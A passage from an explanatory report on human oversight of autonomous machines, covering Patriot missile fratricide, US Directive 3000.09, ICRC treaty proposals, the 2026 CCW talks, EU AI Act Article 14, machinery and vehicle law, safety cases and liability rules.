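A day later, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar and hit it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew received an order to make their launchers ready, which they understood only as preparation. The system was set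 to fire automatically, so it launched as soon as they made the launchers ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's identification system had performed poorly, that batteries shared too little information, and that the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, crews would see about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of their alarms would be friendly aircraft.

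The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. An operator who has a minute and sees only the computer's evidence can add little to its classification, even without automation bias. Most of the measures that would have saved the Tornado had to be in place earlier: narrower criteria, working communications and practice with false alarms.

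### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy on such weapons. It revised a 2012 version but kept the core the same, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. By these definitions, a drone that follows a marked vehicle is semi-autonomous, and one that searches a valley for any tank is autonomous.

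The directive requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but does not require a person to approve each target. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further input from an operator. After contact is lost, it can only end the attack, and it must detect by itself that it has gone outside its limits.

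The directive requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. This standard is harder to meet than any in the civilian cases, because engineers have to anticipate what a clever opponent will do after studying the weapon. The directive also calls for new tests after software changes, and for evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon could minimize the risk of unintended attacks by never firing, but the directive aims to reduce them to "acceptable levels" and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

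Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. A substantial change in its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. To qualify, these weapons must target equipment, not people, and have a supervisor who can step in before they do unacceptable damage. A Patriot battery protecting a base appears to qualify, yet the equipment that Patriots hit by mistake in 2003 had people in it, and the supervisors could not correct the mistake in time. The 2023 version of the directive extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn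 told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The directive does not cover mines.

Outsiders can hardly tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. A Pentagon official who was asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual systems.

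### Changes in Washington in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. President Trump signed it on 5 June, so the update was due in early September, and the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that is out of contact cannot meet that definition during its attack, because nobody can monitor or correct it.

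In targeting doctrine revised in April, American military planners expect AI to start actions while people monitor them, and say the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

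A draft defence bill in Congress, described in Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would write the review process into law. Weapons would need methods for a person to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that enable manual control, and records of how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which would give engineers something like the crash reports that regulators use for driverless cars. A jammed drone could not meet the requirement for a way to intervene unless a timer or automatic abort counts as one. The bill had not passed by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

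Rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage, but Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service.

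### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the bans would cover unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people. The limits, which the ICRC set out in 2021, would restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for instance to places without civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

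| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Possible after senior review | Banned |
| Unpredictable weapons | Must pass realistic tests | Banned |
| Time and area | Must match the commander's intentions | Limited by treaty |
| Intervention during an attack | Not required for every weapon | Required |
| Status | Department policy, with waivers | Binding international law |

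A strict reading of the ICRC's demand for timely intervention would rule out any autonomous weapon that attacks after losing contact, even one aimed at a warship on an empty sea. The other limits seem better suited to that case because they don't require a communications link.

The ban on targeting people does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in APR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Someone who cares only about the number of innocent deaths will disagree, and might prefer a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. Human Rights Watch is closer to the ICRC's view and calls the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

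### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade when the convention's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution that called for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans under discussion. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028.

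Neither plan was adopted. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead.

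In the early hours of 21 November the delegates agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". He said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, a division much like the ICRC's.

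Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would not bind the main military powers unless they joined, but it might still influence them. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying these mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU.

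### Does a decision at launch count as control?

Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control", a term that Liu and Xu trace to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. It has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague. The United States instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a similar lack of agreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

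The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the term a more exact meaning in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they can recognise as their own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons.
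- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly, and a person can fire it without either condition being met. The Patriot's response to the Tornado failed the tracking condition because everyone involved had an overwhelming reason not to shoot down an ally, and the system did not respond to that reason.

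Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a commander can exercise control at launch. The commander knows the kind of target, the area and the time limit, and judges whether an attack within those limits is lawful. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and under the law of war a commander's decision is assessed on the information reasonably available at the time. Responsibility is also clear, they argue, and Hinds herself says that the commander remains accountable, since nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

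The objection is that the situation can change before the strike. A bus may drive into the area, or a soldier may be wounded or try to surrender, which makes attacking that soldier illegal. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. When the weapon has no link to its operators, this may not become apparent to anyone able to cancel the attack.

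The best reply is that tight limits make such changes unlikely. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an area at random, at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one turns up in an area *A* during a time *t* is

1 − e^(−rAt)

With one vehicle per square kilometre every ten hours, *r* is 0.1.

| Attack | Area | Time | Chance that a civilian vehicle arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
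| Drone flying at a marked vehicle | 0.01 km² | 20 seconds | About 1 in 180,000 |
| Short search | 1 km² | 10 minutes | 1.7% |
| Long search | 10 km² | 2 hours | 86% |

Supporters can add that a live operator does not guarantee civilians' safety. APR reports that, according to the UN, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and that people were still controlling the drones remotely.

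Critics object, with good reason, that the calculation treats changes as unrelated to the attack. Soldiers often surrender because they are under attack, and the first explosion wounds them. Shortening the search from two hours to ten minutes does not help a man who raises his hands when he sees the drone. The comparison with artillery also fails, because the gunner chooses where a shell will land, while the commander of a searching weapon chooses only a description of what it may hit.

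The case for control at launch is therefore convincing for a torpedo hunting submarines in a closed military zone, or for a drone with 20 seconds left to reach a tank that its pilot has marked. Few reasons to hold fire are likely to arise, so it matters little that the weapon cannot respond to them. The case is much weaker for a drone that searches a road for people, because facts that would make an attack illegal can appear at any moment, and the drone would have to interpret a raised hand or a wound as well as a person does.

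## Laws that require human oversight of machines no one can steer

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a commander's decision at launch counts as human control. European law on civilian machines appears to require more. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems while they are in use. Taken literally, this would rule out machines that lose contact with their operators, although other parts of the article leave room for them. Britain's law on driverless cars and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty focus instead on who is responsible for a machine that nobody is steering.

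### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of July 2026, requires a system's provider (the company that develops it) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively throughout its use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the EU AI Act's other requirements.

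The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand it, monitor it, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. All these abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate".

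### A robot out of contact for an hour

Suppose a water company sends a robot into a large underground pipe to find bursts. The robot's AI can close valves to limit flooding, but closing one by mistake could cut off a hospital's water. No radio signal reaches the robot for an hour.

| What the overseer should be able to do | During the hour | What designers can provide instead |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the robot and notice problems | No | A runtime monitor, and a log to read afterwards |
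| Reverse its decisions | Not through the robot | Valves that staff can reopen from outside the pipe |
| Stop it in a safe state | No | A timer and an automatic stop |
| Decide not to use it | Only before it enters | Written conditions for each trip |

Read strictly, Article 14 bars the company from using the robot this way, because nobody can monitor or stop it for an hour. The article's purpose supports this reading, since oversight is meant to address risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. If more design measures could replace the overseer, Article 14 would add little to those requirements.

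On a flexible reading, the measures in the right-hand column can be enough. The article allows built-in measures on their own, and the overseer needs the power to stop the robot only where that is appropriate and proportionate. Sharma and Pursiainen also conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and they count limits the system cannot override among the possible oversight measures. But for critical infrastructure, they recommend accepting greater autonomy only if people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

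The flexible reading fits the wording better, since the strict one makes the proportionality clause almost redundant. But the flexible reading does not excuse every loss of contact. If the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second, relays every 120 metres would let it report and receive orders every ten minutes. A company that could install them cheaply would find it hard to show that an hour of silence was proportionate. The valves matter even more, because staff who can reopen them within minutes can prevent much of the harm without contacting the robot.

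No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

### Which robots the article covers, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI that were due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also removed most robots from Article 14's direct scope by leaving AI in machinery to machinery law. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

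| Machine | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Robot whose AI is a safety component of a water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Medical robot whose AI makes it high-risk | Yes, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission finds that medical device law gives equal protection |
| Factory or warehouse robot | No, but machinery law must contain matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |
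| Driverless car or civil drone | No, vehicle and aviation law apply |
| Military robot | No, the Act exempts it |

The pipe robot is also a machine, but Article 14 would apparently still apply to it, because its high-risk status comes from its role in the water supply.

The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". A part now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software for convenience or efficiency does not qualify on that ground. But a part still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, so a provider cannot avoid the duties just by understating the part's purpose.

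If a company sells one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed, but a private water company could still buy an old model of the pipe robot years after Article 14 takes effect.

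### A supervisor for mobile machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can perform all its essential safety functions in its working area without constant interaction with an operator. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its movements and working area, directly or through a device. The machine must still perform its safety functions itself while carrying out these commands.

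The regulation could rule out the pipe robot by requiring that a machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is not active. It defines supervision as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch constantly. But the function must alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention, and it is hard to call it active when no alert can get through. The strict reading is therefore more convincing here than under Article 14, and under that reading the robot would have to stay in contact or stop.

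The rule requires a supervisor only "where relevant", so a manufacturer might argue that a machine in a fenced area, with sensors that detect people and obstacles, does not need one. CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery, describes the rule as introducing the "possibility" of having a supervisor. The Commission is preparing guidance, which will not be legally binding, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

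It must also be possible "at all times" to correct machines that change their own behaviour by learning, so that they remain safe, and the regulation does not qualify this with any wording about proportionality. The requirement might mean only that engineers must be able to change the machine's software throughout its life. If it means that somebody must be able to intervene at any moment, no learning machine could work out of contact. Learning machines must also stay within their defined task and area, which designers can ensure without a radio link.

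The Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14, and could use them to specify what must happen when a link fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that lawmakers meant to reorganise the AI duties, not abolish them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

This European Union regulation does not cover most of the machines in the earlier chapters, because it excludes road vehicles, aircraft, seagoing vessels, weapons and machinery designed for military use. Driverless cars instead need approval under vehicle law, and manufacturers may use simulated tests to get it if they show that the simulator is credible.

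### A company in place of the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel this way safely and legally. This means it must be acceptably safe and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

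The government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, the benchmark in Waymo's crash statistics.

Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the required standard. If the vehicle travels without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator does not have to be ready to brake or steer. A person in the driving seat while the vehicle drives itself cannot be prosecuted for how it drives.

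The British approach suits a machine that must respond quickly, because it does not rely on a supervisor who cannot react in time or blame that supervisor for the failure. But a licence alone does not ensure a good response when something goes wrong. When Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco, everyone knew which company was responsible, yet an emergency dispatcher still waited 53 minutes on the phone. The British Act leaves many of the operator's duties to later regulations, which will have to cover staffing and communications. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

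### Continuing supervision in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. This supervision does not have to include continuous control of the spacecraft from Earth, as Eurasia Review notes.

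A government can therefore supervise a lander in the years before launch, by examining its design and attaching conditions to its licence. The United States does this for the launch itself by limiting the risk to the public. For Hakuto-R, a licence condition could have required ispace to rerun its simulations when it changed the landing site. Supervising the last minute of the descent would have required someone to understand the problem faster than the company's own controllers did.

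The treaty does not specify what evidence a government should ask for, so two governments could both claim to supervise their companies while checking very different things. Eurasia Review proposes a common minimum. Before launch, the operator would declare which decisions the spacecraft may take alone, when that permission expires or shrinks, how engineers tested the exceptions, and what record the spacecraft will send back.

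### Arguing that a machine is safe

A licensing authority can judge such evidence more easily if the developer presents it as a safety case, a structured argument like the one Waymo makes for its cars. A safety case covers a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a main claim, such as "the pipe robot will not cut off the hospital", and breaks it into smaller claims that engineers can support with evidence.

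For the robot, one claim might be that it recognises the valves it must not touch, and another that staff can reopen any other valve within five minutes. The evidence could include simulations, tests in an empty pipe and timed drills with staff. An independent reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together establish the conclusion. If the timed drills took place only during the day, for example, they are weak evidence that staff can reopen a valve within five minutes at night.

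For new kinds of machine, a safety case has an advantage over a checklist because the developer has to explain why the tests are relevant. In a safety case for Schiaparelli, the developers would have had to claim that the parachute model was realistic enough, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

The main weakness of safety cases is that developers write them and want approval, so they may look for evidence that the machine is safe and stop when they have enough. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had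 flown successfully for decades. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, had not done so properly.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. A regulator could pay a separate team to do this and require the developer to answer each objection or accept a tighter operating boundary. The reviewer's independence also depends on who chooses and pays for the review. In the EU, a manufacturer whose machinery needs outside assessment chooses the assessment body, which generally needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report to anyone except the authorities. The manufacturer must, however, declare that it has not applied to another body for the same approval, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one.

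### Oversight between operations

People who cannot correct a machine while it works can still examine what it did and decide whether it may work again. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles in their guidance on AI agents, so a machine that no one can interrupt still needs a record that others can check.

Under the Machinery Regulation, machines that learn must record the safety decisions their software makes, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must cover five years. The regulation requires these records only to let authorities check, on request, that the machine complies with it, so an injured person has to rely on other laws to obtain them.

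Authorities also need to hear about accidents. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists serious incident reporting and monitoring after sale among the AI duties that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. Under the AI Act, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

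Regulators also have limited time to act, measured in days. Suppose 1,000 robots share a fault that causes a serious accident once every 100,000 hours of work, and each robot works ten hours a day. The fleet will have an accident every ten days on average. If the company reports the first after 15 days and the authority needs another week to withdraw permission, about two more will happen in the meantime. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so reporting them would give an earlier warning.

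With only one robot, the same fault would cause an accident about once in 27 years, and the authority would have almost nothing to learn from. Oversight between operations is even weaker for a lander that makes one descent, or for a submarine that is lost along with its logs.

An authority can save time by granting permission for a limited period, so that the machine must stop unless somebody renews the permission. Like the timer on the pipe robot, this does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Operators also need to check the machine's condition when contact returns. As Eurasia Review warns, a command that was correct when sent may be dangerous by the time a spacecraft receives it, because the craft may have moved or used fuel while out of contact.

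The British Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information about a self-driving vehicle or to give false safety information about one. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This rule could punish conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging.

### Who answers when everyone followed the design

Suppose the pipe robot passes its review and stays within its limits, but still closes the wrong valve and a patient is harmed. The robot's designers, the water company and the reviewer may all have taken reasonable care. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomy in critical infrastructure blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. If the patient had to prove negligence, they might receive no compensation.

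Several laws avoid this by making somebody pay without proof of negligence.

| Harm | Who pays | What the victim has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A defective product injures someone in the EU | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury |
| A self-driving car injures someone in Britain | Normally the car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |
| A spacecraft causes damage on the ground | The launching state | That the spacecraft caused the damage |
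| A spacecraft damages another in space | The state at fault | Fault by that state or by people for whom it is responsible |

The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Neither official approval nor an accident settles whether it does. If the manufacturer openly accepted a one-in-100,000 chance of closing the wrong valve in its safety case, it could argue that the robot was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect, even though the patient was harmed. In many EU countries it could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Taylor Wessing (2026) therefore advises manufacturers to consider the state of science and technology in their risk assessments,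 even while there are no official standards.

The British rule for cars is better for victims, because they do not have to find a defect in software they have never seen. The insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A launching state is also strictly liable for damage on the ground. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada 3 million Canadian dollars.

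Strict liability also gives companies a reason to go beyond the approved design. Suppose a better valve check costs €10,000 and would prevent a one-in-1,000 chance of €50 million in damage. The check would reduce expected damage by €50,000, so a company that must pay for the damage should install it. A company whose approval protects it from claims would save €10,000 by leaving it out.

Compensation does not identify who made a bad decision, and sometimes nobody made one. The person who accepted the residual risk should still have to explain that decision and reconsider it before the machine is used again. On the Moon, compensation would also be uncertain. If a lander followed its approved design and damaged another country's equipment, the equipment's owner would have to show that somebody was at fault, and the lander's operator could use the approval as evidence against that claim.
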